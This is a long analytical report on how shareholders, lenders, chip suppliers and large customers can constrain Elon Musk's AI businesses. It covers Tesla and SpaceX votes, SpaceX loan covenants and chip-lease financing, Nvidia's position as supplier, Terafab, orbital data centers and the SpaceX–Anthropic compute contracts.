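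Courts can also stop a founder from changing the rules in his own favour after others have invested. A Delaware court blocked a plan by the internet company Cloudflare to restructure its shares to keep its founders in control, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*. The same court has set a January hearing on Meta's plan to create non-voting shares. SpaceX avoided this problem by putting non-voting shares in its charter before the offering. It is also a Texas company, so Delaware's corporate law does not govern it.

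### Tesla's shareholders can say no

Musk owns about a fifth of Tesla, and every Tesla share carries one vote. In January 2024 he wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI without about 25% of the votes, and that he would otherwise prefer to build products elsewhere. He had already founded xAI. A founder without a majority can still press shareholders by threatening to take his ideas to another company.

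In June 2024 a pension fund and two other Tesla shareholders sued Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware over xAI. They argued that Tesla had presented itself as an AI company, so Musk had betrayed it by starting a rival, hiring away its staff and diverting its resources. CNBC had reported that Musk told Nvidia to send thousands of chips reserved for Tesla to X and xAI first. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to install them. The suit did not prevent xAI from growing or merging with SpaceX.

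A similar suit would be harder to bring today. Tesla moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in the same month, and in 2025 it began requiring shareholders to hold at least 3% of its stock to bring a derivative suit. Under the old rules, a shareholder with nine shares persuaded a Delaware judge to cancel Musk's 2018 pay award, although the state's supreme court restored it in December 2025. SpaceX's shareholders would have even weaker grounds for complaint if Musk started another AI company, because SpaceX's charter allows him to compete with the company.

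Tesla's board invested in xAI even though the shareholders' advisory vote on the investment had failed. Most of the shareholders who expressed a view had been in favour, so this is not a clear case of a board overruling its shareholders. Because the vote was advisory, the decision belonged to the directors whatever the result.

Tesla's shareholders would have a binding vote on the proposed merger with SpaceX. Musk's votes could decide the outcome at SpaceX, but at Tesla he would need the holders of half of all shares, not just half of the votes cast, as he explained in EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla-SpaceX Merger Vote Would Need 50% of Shares* (2026). Not voting would therefore have the same effect as voting against the merger.

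If Musk can count his own 20%, he needs another 30% of all shares, which is three in every eight that other people own. If those people vote only 70% of their shares, he needs about 54% of the shares they vote. The xAI investment received about 1.06 billion votes in favor, roughly a third of all Tesla shares, so the same level of support would not be enough. *The biggest hurdle to a SpaceX merger with Tesla isn’t Elon Musk* (Chittum, 2026) names Tesla's shareholders as the main obstacle. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Is Nearing a Deal for Tesla* (Phillips, 2026) reports Musk saying that the vote "may or may not succeed".

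Tesla's shareholders could use this vote to demand a better price, or even conditions on how the combined company uses its AI. A higher price is much more likely, because it would benefit all of them, while they may disagree about AI. Any conditions would also need to be in a contract that someone could enforce later, because the vote happens only once.

Tesla's shareholders can outvote Musk now, but after a merger with SpaceX they probably could not, just as SpaceX's other shareholders cannot today. Mullick (2026), in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk*, reported that a merger could give him 56% of the votes. SpaceX's present rules imply a larger majority. He would have about 72% of the votes if SpaceX doubled its number of shares to buy Tesla, paid only in Class A shares and gave him a fifth of the new shares.

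## What can lenders demand in return for their money?

Lenders can demand interest, limits on the borrower's business, and the right to take property if the borrower breaks its promises. SpaceX's lenders have obtained all of these, but none of the loan terms SpaceX has disclosed concerns how it trains or uses AI. Lenders charged SpaceX much more in late 2026 than they had in the summer, but this added only about 4% to the yearly cost of its new chips, and there is little sign that the increase slowed Elon Musk down.

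### How a loan gives the lender power

A lender's simplest source of power is the interest rate. If it is high enough, the borrower may decide that a cluster is no longer worth building. Covenants can go further by forbidding particular decisions, such as selling a business, or by requiring the borrower to pass a financial test every quarter.

A borrower that misses a payment or breaks a covenant is in default, and the lender can usually demand immediate repayment of the whole loan and take any collateral. Few borrowers can repay everything at once, so the lender can offer to waive the default in exchange for concessions such as a higher interest rate or cuts to the borrower's budget. Many loan contracts also treat a default on another large debt as a default on the loan they cover, so a dispute with one lender can quickly involve the rest.

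In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992), the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton explained why a lender might get control only some of the time. In their model, a founder without money needs an investor. The investor cares only about being paid, while the founder also enjoys running the company. They cannot foresee every decision, so their contract has to settle who will decide. Who has control can depend on something a court could verify, such as the company's earnings.

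Suppose Harbour AI owes its bank $60 million and must choose between training another model and selling its chips. Its founder would pay $20 million to stay in charge.

| | Proceeds from training | Proceeds from selling the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Good year | $160 million or $40 million, equally likely | $70 million |
| Bad year | $30 million | $60 million |

In a good year, training brings in $100 million on average, but the bank would rather sell, because a sale repays it in full and training might not. In a bad year, the founder would rather train, because a sale would leave nothing after the bank took its $60 million. That choice loses $30 million to gain something worth $20 million to the founder. Giving the founder control in good years and the bank control in bad ones leads to the better decision each time. Aghion and Bolton showed that a contract like this, which is roughly how debt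 works, can be the best available when the investor could not expect to get its money back if the founder always decided.

A bad year here means one in which the lender may not be repaid. If Harbour made a fortune from a dangerous model, it could repay its lender, so its founder would stay in charge.

### What lenders do after a borrower breaks a covenant

For *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (2012), Greg Nini, David Smith and Amir Sufi searched the regulatory filings of American non-financial companies from 1996 to 2008 for broken financial covenants. They found that 10–20% of companies reported a violation in any given year. They then examined how the violators' behavior changed, allowing for differences in financial condition between violators and other companies.

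Companies cut capital spending and acquisitions immediately after violating their loan terms. They also reduced their debts, paid less to shareholders and replaced their chief executives more often. Many of these changes coincided with new, stricter loan terms. Profits and share prices later improved, so Nini, Smith and Sufi concluded that lenders' intervention made the average violator more valuable. Some of these companies might have cut spending and recovered anyway, since they were already in trouble, but the speed of the changes suggests that lenders had an effect.

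This is good evidence for a check on spending. The result about chief executives probably does not apply to SpaceX, where nobody can remove Musk without his consent.

SpaceX has needed lenders to overlook defaults. In February 2025 a group of banks agreed to lend it up to $1.5 billion on request. When SpaceX took out a much larger loan in March 2026, these banks waived "certain specified defaults" and rewrote their covenants to match the new loan. Two months later they raised the limit to $5 billion. The banks had little reason to be strict, because SpaceX owed them nothing on this credit line at the end of March, and being strict risked losing a valuable customer.

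### Who has lent to Musk's AI businesses

The table lists the main debts in order. Details of the first two and of Valor's backers come mostly from press reports and company announcements.

| Date | Debt | Amount | Interest rate | Security | Lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Loans to Twitter | $13 billion | About 11% on the largest part sold in 2025 | Mostly Twitter's assets | Seven banks |
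| Mid-2025 | xAI loans and bonds | $5 billion | 12.5% on the bonds | xAI's assets | Investors found by Morgan Stanley |
| From late 2025 | Valor chip leases | About $20 billion of payments | Included in the rent | Chips | Valor and its backers |
| March 2026 | SpaceX bridge loan | $20 billion | 4.58% at the end of March | None | A group of banks |
| June 2026 | SpaceX bonds | At least $20 billion | Up to 6.65% | None | Bond investors |
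| October–November 2026 | Notes for leased chips | $44 billion | Mostly 7.7–8.3% | Chips and SpaceX's rent | Funds run by Apollo, Goldman Sachs, BlackRock and others |

The banks that lent to Twitter had planned to sell the loans to investors within months. Interest rates then rose and advertisers left, so selling would have meant a large loss, and the banks kept most of the loans for more than two years. X kept paying interest, so the banks had no missed payment to use against Musk, and there is little sign that they influenced how he ran the site. In early 2025, after X's stake in xAI had made the loans look safer, the banks sold nearly all of them, mostly for 97 cents on the dollar or more. SpaceX repaid the remaining debt in March 2026.

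xAI's own borrowing in 2025 was expensive. It consisted of about $3 billion of bonds and two loans of about $1 billion each. Together with X, xAI took in at least $16 billion that year from loans and chip financing, and used at least $6.8 billion to repay older debts.

### How the Valor leases work

Valor, Antonio Gracias's firm, leased chips to xAI in four steps.

1. Valor set up a fund for computing equipment and raised money for it from investors, including Nvidia.
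2. The fund borrowed more. In January 2026, for example, the investment firm Apollo led a $3.5 billion loan toward a $5.4 billion purchase.
3. The fund acquired Nvidia chips and leased them to an xAI company, which also had to pay for maintenance and insurance.
4. xAI's rent repays the fund's lenders and gives its investors their return.

xAI thus gets the use of chips now in exchange for fixed payments later, much as if it had borrowed the money to buy them. American accounting rules treat some leases of this kind as loans. If a company already controls an asset and then sells it and rents it back, it can record a sale only if the buyer really takes control. The buyer has not done so if, for example, the lease covers most of the asset's useful life or the rent is worth nearly as much as the asset. A five-year lease on chips that last about five years would probably fail that test. SpaceX's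 accounts therefore record the money as debt and part of the rent as interest, and its auditor accepted this treatment.

At the end of March 2026 SpaceX owed $29.1 billion, including the $20 billion bridge loan. Most of the other $9.1 billion was chip financing of this kind. If xAI were paying $20 billion over five years for only $9 billion of equipment, its interest rate would be about 34%, which is hard to believe. Much of the $20 billion in payments must be for equipment that SpaceX had not yet recorded. At an interest rate of 12.5%, the same payments would cover about $14 billion of chips.

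Valor is unlikely to be a strict lender. If xAI missed its rent, Gracias would have to press for payment as head of Valor while protecting the company's interests as a SpaceX director. Valor's funds also held SpaceX shares worth about $68 billion at the June offering price, more than three times the total lease payments. Valor's share funds and its chip fund may have different investors, but Gracias has a reason to avoid a public fight that would hurt the shares.

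### SpaceX's cheaper loans

The bridge loan was meant to last only until SpaceX found longer-term money. It was unsecured, but X and xAI companies guaranteed it, so the banks could make claims on them as well as on SpaceX. The loan runs to September 2027, and SpaceX can extend it by six months for a fee.

Credit ratings helped SpaceX borrow more. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and many insurers and pension funds are allowed to buy only a little debt rated below investment grade, the agencies' category for safer borrowers. SpaceX received investment-grade ratings in June 2026 (Euronews, *SpaceX lands investment-grade ratings as shares tumble*, 2026) and started its first investment-grade bond sale a few days later. Dina (2026), in *SpaceX kicks off its debut investment-grade bond sale*, wrote that the sale would fund AI data centers, but some of the money probably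 repaid the bridge loan, since SpaceX had promised to repay that loan from certain new debts.

Even then some investors had doubts, because SpaceX was burning cash and relying on future growth, according to The Business Times' *‘A lot of leeway’* (2026). The price of the bonds soon fell sharply, which gave investors a reason to ask for more the next time SpaceX borrowed.

### The $44 billion for Nvidia chips

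SpaceX next borrowed in October, when Musk announced on the 25th that it had closed $40 billion of debt for chips. Apollo and the bank Goldman Sachs set the final terms of the same deal on 20 November, for about $44 billion. EconoTimes' *Apollo, Goldman Sachs Price Approximately $44 Billion in SpaceX GPU Notes* (2026) reported that the firms enlarged the deal because investors wanted to buy more than was on offer.

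SpaceX is borrowing indirectly, through Saturn Funding Trust, which an Apollo company manages. According to *华尔街官宣迄今最大GPU租赁融资，就算是SpaceX也得支付“AI溢价”* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, the trust will buy Vera Rubin chips and lease them to SpaceX in batches, each for about five years. SpaceX's quarterly rent should be enough to repay all of the trust's debt, and a "hell-or-high-water" clause obliges SpaceX to pay whatever happens, even if the chips perform worse than expected. The trust's debts stay off SpaceX's balance sheet, which may help SpaceX keep its rating, although it will still have to report its own obligation to pay rent. If the trust buys the chips before SpaceX controls them, SpaceX also makes no sale that an auditor could reject.

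In *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread*, DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) expected in October rates of about 7.75% on a safer part of the debt backed by chips and 8.3% on the lowest-rated part. The final rates were close. 财联社 reported that $25.2 billion of the debt pays 8.259% and another $4.4 billion pays 7.666%, while the average American investment-grade bond paid about 5.95% that day. In *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX’s debt*, Hoffman (2026) put the rate on the most expensive part as high as 8.75%.

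The rating agency Fitch kept SpaceX's rating unchanged after the deal became public, according to *SpaceX Falls 3% Despite Fitch Holding Rating After $40B GPU Lease* (Moadel, 2026).

### What SpaceX's covenants forbid

The bridge loan has the most detailed covenants that SpaceX has disclosed. Each has exceptions, but they restrict the following.

| Covenant | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Liens | Giving other lenders a claim on SpaceX's property |
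| Subsidiary debt | Borrowing by companies that SpaceX owns, whose own lenders would be first in line for those companies' assets |
| Fundamental changes | Certain mergers, and selling Starlink or another major business outside the group |
| Nature of the business | Moving into very different kinds of business |
| Leverage | Letting net debt exceed 3.75 times yearly earnings, or 4.25 times for a year after a large acquisition |

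The ban on selling Starlink keeps SpaceX's most reliable earnings available to repay the lenders. It would also make it hard for Musk to separate Starlink from the AI business while the loan lasted, even if shareholders preferred it.

The leverage covenant is the strongest check on spending. Earnings here means earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs, and SpaceX may subtract 85% of its cash from its debts:

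Leverage = (debt − 0.85 × cash) / yearly earnings

At the end of March 2026, SpaceX had $29.1 billion of debt, $15.9 billion of cash and about $6.0 billion of earnings over the previous year. If all the debt counts, the ratio was 2.6. SpaceX also had $7.8 billion of securities it could sell. If it had used its cash and securities to cover the next quarter's $16 billion shortfall, the ratio would have reached about 3.8, just over the normal limit. SpaceX might have qualified for the higher limit because of the xAI takeover, but it could not have kept spending at this rate for another quarter without breaking the covenant or raising more equity.

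The public offering in June solved the problem by leaving SpaceX with far more cash and securities than it owed. The covenant had given Musk a strong reason to sell shares or slow down, and he was able to sell shares without losing control.

The covenant could matter again once SpaceX has spent that money. The credit line has the same test and runs until 2031. Suppose SpaceX has used up its cash and owes $73 billion: the $9 billion of other debt from March, $20 billion of bonds and the trust's $44 billion. It would need yearly earnings of $19.5 billion to stay within the limit. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned at least $5.2 billion on this measure, or about $21 billion a year, which would leave little room for a fall in AI revenue. But the trust's debt might not count, and SpaceX could probably cancel the credit line if it still owed nothing on it.

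### Do any loan terms restrict how the AI is used?

None of the covenants SpaceX has disclosed mentions testing, releasing or using AI. The limit on changing its business comes closest, but SpaceX was already an AI company when it took out the loan, so it can train a more dangerous model without entering a new business. Loan contracts also usually include a promise to obey the law, so a serious violation could be a default, but that promise adds no limits on AI where the law has none.

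In January 2026 regulators in several countries investigated Grok, xAI's chatbot, over sexualized images of real people, which gave lenders a reason to ask for more. Two months later, banks still lent SpaceX $20 billion at less than 5% interest. They probably judged that any fines would be small compared with SpaceX's earnings.

The closest lenders have come to controlling how the chips are used is trying to restrict where they go. Musk wants to put data centers in orbit, where a lender could not repossess them. *SpaceX Lenders Horrified at Elon's Genius Idea* (Wilkins, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that lenders in the new chip deal tried to prevent this. An earlier proposal would have let them bring a legal challenge to a launch. The final terms are not public, and *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026) reports that the lease may contain no written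 promise to keep the chips on Earth. Apollo and Goldman Sachs have said only that the chips are for computing on the ground.

These lenders objected to something Musk had called a main reason for merging xAI with SpaceX, so they were willing to interfere with more than his budget. But they wanted to protect their collateral, and even a firm promise would have left SpaceX free to train anything it liked in Memphis or buy other chips to launch.

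Lenders could include AI safety terms in their loans. Some already lower a company's interest rate, often by less than a tenth of a percentage point, if it meets environmental targets. On $44 billion, a tenth of a point is $44 million a year, less than half a day's capital spending at SpaceX's fourth-quarter rate. A condition about AI would need a much larger penalty, such as the right to demand early repayment. A lender that insisted on this would risk losing the borrower to one that didn't.

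### Chips as collateral

AI chips may become outdated before the borrower has finished paying for them. KBRA, a rating agency that has assessed the Saturn trust, argued in *AI Compute Financings* (2026) that the main question is whether customers will still pay a good price for the chips when the first contract ends, rather than whether the chips will still work.

Bernstein estimated that Vera Rubin chips provide about 1.8 times as much computing per dollar as the previous generation. If every new generation improves by that much, and old chips are worth only what it would cost to replace their computing power, chips lose about 44% of their value with each generation. The table applies this rate to the $44 billion deal, assuming that the chips cost the full $44 billion and that SpaceX makes five equal yearly payments at 8.26% interest.

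| End of year | Debt remaining | Value if a new generation arrives every two years | Value if one arrives every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36.5 billion | $32.8 billion | $24.4 billion |
| 2 | $28.5 billion | $24.4 billion | $13.6 billion |
| 3 | $19.7 billion | $18.2 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 4 | $10.3 billion | $13.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 5 | 0 | $10.1 billion | $2.3 billion |

With a new generation of chips every year, selling the existing chips after two years would repay less than half of the remaining debt. The actual sale price could be higher during a shortage of computing power, as in late 2026. It could be lower if SpaceX defaulted because demand for AI had collapsed, since other owners would probably be selling chips too.

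Lenders would also find the chips hard to repossess. The roughly 5,900 racks that $44 billion could buy would draw about 1.3 gigawatts and would be housed in SpaceX's buildings, using its power and cooling. A new owner would need another site of that size or SpaceX's cooperation.

The lenders must therefore rely mainly on SpaceX's promise to pay. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) suggested before the deal that an investment-grade rating on such debt could rest on the borrower, on contracts with the chips' users or on the chip supplier's credit. The hell-or-high-water clause suggests that this rating rests on the borrower. Investors also demanded a higher rate on the main part of the chip debt than on SpaceX's existing unsecured bonds, which suggests the same. The complicated new structure may explain some of the difference, but investors did not think the chips made this debt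 safer than SpaceX's ordinary bonds.

### When a large debt favors the borrower

A lender's threat to take the collateral is weak if the lender would lose a lot of money by taking it. Suppose a company owes $28.5 billion and has nothing except chips worth $13.6 billion, as in the second year of the table's last column. Its lenders would do better to accept any reliable offer above $13.6 billion than to seize the chips. The owner could use this to ask for lower payments, more time, or possibly another loan to finish the cluster. The lenders might agree to the loan if the finished cluster was likely to earn enough to repay them.

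The borrower has an advantage once the debt exceeds what the lender could recover by enforcing the loan, and the advantage grows with the difference. It also depends on the lender's size, because a bank that could fail over one loan can't safely call it in, while a larger one might accept the loss, partly to warn other borrowers.

xAI on its own could have reached this point. SpaceX has not, because its lenders can also make claims on the rest of the business, including Starlink, and its debts of about $73 billion are only 4% of its value at the offering price. Musk would risk far more than some chips by refusing to pay. His lenders are large too. Apollo manages about $1.07 trillion, and it shares the chip debt with other firms. Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026) names BlackRock, Goldman Sachs' asset management arm and clients of the investment firm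 KKR among the main buyers.

For now, SpaceX and its lenders have little reason to challenge each other. If AI revenue fell sharply and SpaceX kept borrowing, the lenders could gain power as the company approached its covenant limits. They could then lose some of that power if the debt grew larger than the amount they could recover.

### Did higher rates slow Musk down?

The largest part of the chip debt carried an interest rate about 1.6 percentage points above the highest rate SpaceX had paid on its bonds in June. With the same capital recovery factor used for the cost of clusters, borrowing $44 billion over five years costs $10.6 billion a year at 6.65% and $11.1 billion at 8.26%. At the 12.5% that xAI paid in 2025, it would cost $12.4 billion a year. Interest rates make only a modest difference because the chips last such a short time that most of each payment goes toward their price.

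Half a billion dollars a year is very little compared with what the chips could earn. If SpaceX rented them out at the price per gigawatt that Google agreed to pay, they would bring in about $57 billion a year. Rents may fall far below that price, but a fifth of the $57 billion would cover the debt payments, though not power or buildings.

SpaceX did not scale back its plans as rates rose. The deal grew from $40.2 billion to $44 billion, and in October SpaceX's finance chief still expected capital spending to rise sharply in the fourth quarter. Musk said the new money was for chips arriving in the first half of 2027 and would hardly affect spending before then (Stanciuc, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceX has raised $40bn in debt*), so a slowdown might not appear until 2027. He might also have borrowed more if rates had been lower, but outsiders cannot observe this.

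Musk also said that SpaceX can repay most of the debt early. If rates fall, it can borrow elsewhere and pay these lenders off, as it did with xAI's expensive bonds. The lenders can't demand early repayment as long as SpaceX meets the terms of the debt.

Lenders would restrain an AI company far more by refusing to lend than by charging another 1.6 points. In the same posts, Musk wrote that lenders had almost stopped financing companies with no substantial revenue outside AI data centers, and predicted that many of the more than 200 firms that rent out AI computing would fail or merge. He has an interest in making SpaceX look stronger than its competitors. But if he is right, the lenders' caution may help him, because those firms compete with SpaceX for chips and customers.

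## How much power do chip suppliers and large customers have over an AI owner?

Chip suppliers can delay an AI owner's next cluster, and a large customer can withdraw much of the money that pays for it. Neither is known to have decided what Elon Musk's companies train. In late 2026 SpaceX bought most of its AI chips from Nvidia and got about two-thirds of its AI revenue from Anthropic, a competitor that rents SpaceX's clusters.

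### The companies behind a cluster

Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. TSMC also attaches stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processors with data quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory in large volumes. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the machines that print the finest circuits.

| Part of the chain | Largest firm | Share | Measured by |
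|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia | Over 60% | World AI computing capacity, early 2026 |
| Making chips for other companies | TSMC | 71% | Revenue, third quarter of 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | 62% | Shipments, second quarter of 2025 |
| Machines for the finest circuits | ASML | 100% | Sales |

The first three shares are estimates by Epoch AI and the market research firms TrendForce and Counterpoint.

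An owner who switched from Nvidia to another chip designer would still depend on TSMC, which also makes the main AI chips of Google, Amazon and AMD. But TSMC has little direct power over Musk, because its customer is Nvidia. It could single out SpaceX only with Nvidia's help, or by refusing to make chips that SpaceX had designed itself.

Electricity is easier to find elsewhere. An owner can buy it from the grid or burn gas on site, although three firms make most of the world's large gas turbines. In July 2026, a lawsuit threatened SpaceX's electricity supply. According to 钛媒体's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险*, a Chinese news report, the suit asked a court to shut down the turbines at Colossus 2 because SpaceX was running them without the required permits. A shutdown could have endangered part of the Anthropic contract. SpaceX's AI revenue almost tripled that quarter, so the suit cannot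 have taken much of the site offline over the summer.

### Nvidia as seller, investor and source of collateral

Nvidia sold xAI most of its chips, bought shares in it twice, and invested in the Valor fund that leases chips to it. According to press reports in October 2025, Nvidia planned to contribute up to $2 billion of the fund's $20 billion. Nvidia's chips also secure much of SpaceX's newest debt, and each better chip Nvidia releases reduces the value of that collateral.

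Nvidia has backed Reflection AI, a company that rents computing from SpaceX. Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* that Reflection would pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029, which gave Nvidia ties to both the buyer and the seller.

A supplier that invests in a buyer can get the money back through orders. Suppose Nvidia puts $1 billion into a chip fund, other investors add $1 billion, and the fund borrows $3 billion. If the fund spends all $5 billion on Nvidia's equipment, Nvidia earns about $3.75 billion in gross profit at a margin of about 75%. It would still be well ahead if its stake in the fund became worthless.

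Nvidia gains chip sales by investing in a customer only if it could not have sold the same chips to someone else. During a shortage it usually can, so the investment mostly affects who buys them. Nvidia may want to keep companies like xAI growing because Google and Amazon, two of its largest customers, also design chips that compete with its own.

Nvidia tied investment to the use of its chips in a plan it announced with OpenAI in September 2025. It would invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt of Nvidia's systems, though the companies later replaced the plan with a smaller investment. AMD, a much weaker seller, had to offer more. It gave OpenAI the right to buy up to about a tenth of AMD for almost nothing if OpenAI bought enough chips and AMD's share price rose. A chip designer that needs customers may therefore offer them a stake in the company.

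Nvidia does not depend on SpaceX in that way. SpaceX's AI segment had $16.4 billion in capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). If two-thirds of that went to computing equipment, and all the equipment came from Nvidia, SpaceX supplied about a tenth of the $115.8 billion that Nvidia took in during a recent quarter. Nvidia would notice losing SpaceX, but it could find other buyers while chips were scarce.

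### Who decides where scarce chips go

Even very rich buyers have had to ask Nvidia for chips. Oracle's Larry Ellison said in 2024 that he and Musk had spent a dinner begging Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for more. Huang said that year that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly and avoided sending them to customers whose data centers were not ready.

Jonathan Ross, who then ran the rival chip company Groq, told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that customers kept their meetings with him quiet because they feared Nvidia would delay their orders. American antitrust officials reportedly asked whether Nvidia penalized buyers who also used other chips. Nvidia replied that it won on merit and that customers could choose what suited them. These reports don't document a case in which Nvidia refused to sell chips to an AI company, let alone one in which it refused because of what the company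 planned to train.

The best evidence about Musk's position is a redirected Tesla order, which CNBC reported in June 2024 from internal Nvidia emails. In December 2023, Nvidia staff wrote that Musk was putting X ahead of Tesla. He redirected 12,000 H100 chips from Tesla to X, and Tesla was to get 12,000 that X had ordered for January and June 2024. CNBC estimated that this delayed more than $500 million of Tesla's chips by months. Musk said the chips would otherwise have sat in a warehouse.

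Nvidia carried out Musk's decision. It could have insisted on the original deliveries but had no obvious reason to, since the two companies together were still buying the same number of chips. A supplier that didn't mind whether its chips went to a carmaker or a social network is unlikely to object to a particular AI model. Tesla's other shareholders had the most reason to object, but they learned about the swap six months later.

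### Could Musk make his own chips?

Terafab is Musk's main attempt to reduce his dependence on chip suppliers. SpaceX and Tesla announced the chipmaking project in March 2026, and Intel joined in April. *Inside Terafab* (Yu, 2026) described the project's purpose as securing enough computing for Tesla, SpaceX and xAI.

SpaceX told investors that, as of June, it had settled only a general framework with Tesla, and that the projects, their timing and their cost were still undecided. Its filing also warned that neither Tesla nor Intel had to stay in the project, as SpaceWar's *The S-1* (2026) points out.

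The plan has since become more definite. EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas* (2026) reported in November that the companies intended to make chips in Grimes County, Texas, after an initial investment of $16.8 billion. Construction of a second site had begun in April at Tesla's Austin campus. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) gave a 2027 target for test chips and put the cost of the wider expansion at $119 billion.

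SpaceX can afford the first stage of Terafab, which costs less than half of the company's expected capital spending for the fourth quarter. Learning to make advanced chips is harder. TSMC has decades of experience, and in 2025 it planned to invest $165 billion in Arizona alone. SpaceX's long-term goal for Terafab is to make a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of computing hardware a year. At Epoch's price of $26 billion per gigawatt, a year's output would be worth $26 trillion, so the goal is better understood as an aspiration than as a production plan.

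A working Terafab would make SpaceX less dependent on Nvidia and TSMC, but dependent on Intel's expertise and ASML's machines. It would arrive too late for the clusters SpaceX is building now, and SpaceX has just agreed to lease Nvidia chips for about five years.

### Could Musk move the clusters into space?

SpaceX expects to start launching its solar-powered orbital data centers as early as 2028. They would let it avoid power companies and many disputes over land, but it would still depend on chip suppliers. Engineers also could not easily repair or replace the chips after launch.

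According to SpaceX's filing, 100 gigawatts a year would require launching about a million metric tons, which works out to about 10,000 tons per gigawatt. The launch cost can then be roughly estimated from the price per kilogram.

| Launch price | Cost of launching one gigawatt |
|---|---|
| $2,700 per kilogram, the first Falcon 9 | $27 billion |
| $185 per kilogram, SpaceX's aim for Starship | $1.9 billion |

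Epoch estimates that everything except the computing equipment costs $12 billion per gigawatt for a data center on the ground. Launching a gigawatt of computing into orbit would cost more than that at any price above $1,200 per kilogram, even before SpaceX paid for the satellites. Orbit could be competitive if Starship comes close to its target price, but not at the early Falcon price.

Launching a million tons a year would also be difficult. That is roughly 450 times the 2,200 or so tons SpaceX launched in 2025, and it would take 27 Starship launches a day at 100 tons each. One gigawatt of orbital computing would take only about 100 launches, which is more plausible. SpaceX would also need permission from launch and satellite regulators, and it warned investors that orbital computing might never be commercially viable. SpaceWar noted that the program did not yet appear among SpaceX's assets.

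For the next few years, at least, Musk will need Nvidia's chips and a power supply on the ground. The scale of SpaceX's spending in Memphis is better evidence of this than its contracts to rent out ground clusters until 2029, which SpaceWar also cited as a sign that SpaceX does not believe its own timetable. SpaceX can end the main contract early, and old clusters can earn rent while new ones go into orbit.

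### What Anthropic agreed to pay

SpaceX first rented its Colossus 1 cluster to Anthropic to earn money from hardware it could not use well itself. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarized a Bloomberg report that connection delays and mismatched chips had made it hard to link Colossus 1 to SpaceX's other data centers. The deal then grew quickly.

| Date of terms | Monthly payment | Maximum total | Exit for either side |
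|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | $1.25 billion | About $45 billion | 90 days' notice |
| June 2026 | $1.25 billion | $44–46 billion | 90 days' notice, after three months |
| September 2026 | Not reported | $84.5 billion | 90 days' notice |
| October 2026 | About $3.1 billion from December | $120.5 billion | 90 days' notice, after January or March 2027 |

Willison (2026) quoted the May terms from SpaceX's first public filing, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the total. The September figure is in 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). The newest terms are in Anthropic's October filing, which Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared with SpaceX's June prospectus in *Anthropic and SpaceX*.

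Either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, but neither can give notice until early 2027, so both are committed only until that spring. The $120.5 billion is the most Anthropic might pay if both sides keep the agreements going into 2029.

SpaceX's AI segment had operating costs of $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, before the deal. Anthropic's original rent of $3.75 billion a quarter would have covered them. By the third quarter Anthropic was paying about $5.0 billion. If the segment earned about $1 billion, this rent was about three-quarters of its operating costs. The rent was less than a third of the segment's capital spending. From December the rent should be $9.3 billion a quarter, while SpaceX's spending is also rising.

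Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* gave a much more flattering comparison, in which the original rent would repay SpaceX's investment in under a month. It used a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt, which seems to leave out the chips. Under the original terms, Anthropic was renting about 325,000 chips, including all of Colossus 1. On Epoch's estimates, that equipment and its buildings cost around $22 billion, so the rent would repay them in about a year and a half, which is still very fast.

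### Who depends on whom?

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, reported that Anthropic was the unnamed "Customer B" that supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and had overtaken the American government as SpaceX's largest customer. If Anthropic had paid nothing that quarter and SpaceX's costs had stayed the same, SpaceX's AI segment would have lost about $4 billion. The company as a whole would have had almost no earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, and could in time have breached its loan covenants. Anthropic's departure could therefore give SpaceX's lenders power they do not have now.

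SpaceX has played down this risk. In May, the Securities and Exchange Commission asked why it had not filed the Anthropic agreements, and SpaceX replied that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" during the shortage. SpaceX had a legal reason to say so, because companies must file contracts on which their business substantially depends. The contract it was describing was also less than half the size of the present one.

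The claim was probably true in June. Google has since begun paying SpaceX $920 million a month, and Musk says Google wants more computing (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). But replacing Anthropic's full rent would take more than three customers of that size, and Google can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. If demand for computing fell, both might leave at once, and SpaceX would struggle to replace either.

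SpaceX's plans assume that rents won't fall soon. 凤凰网 reported that SpaceX forecasts $300–500 billion in revenue from AI infrastructure once it has 10 gigawatts running. That is $30–50 billion per gigawatt, close to what Google pays now. If competition pushed rents down to Epoch's estimate of the yearly cost of owning a cluster, the same 10 gigawatts would bring in only $85 billion.

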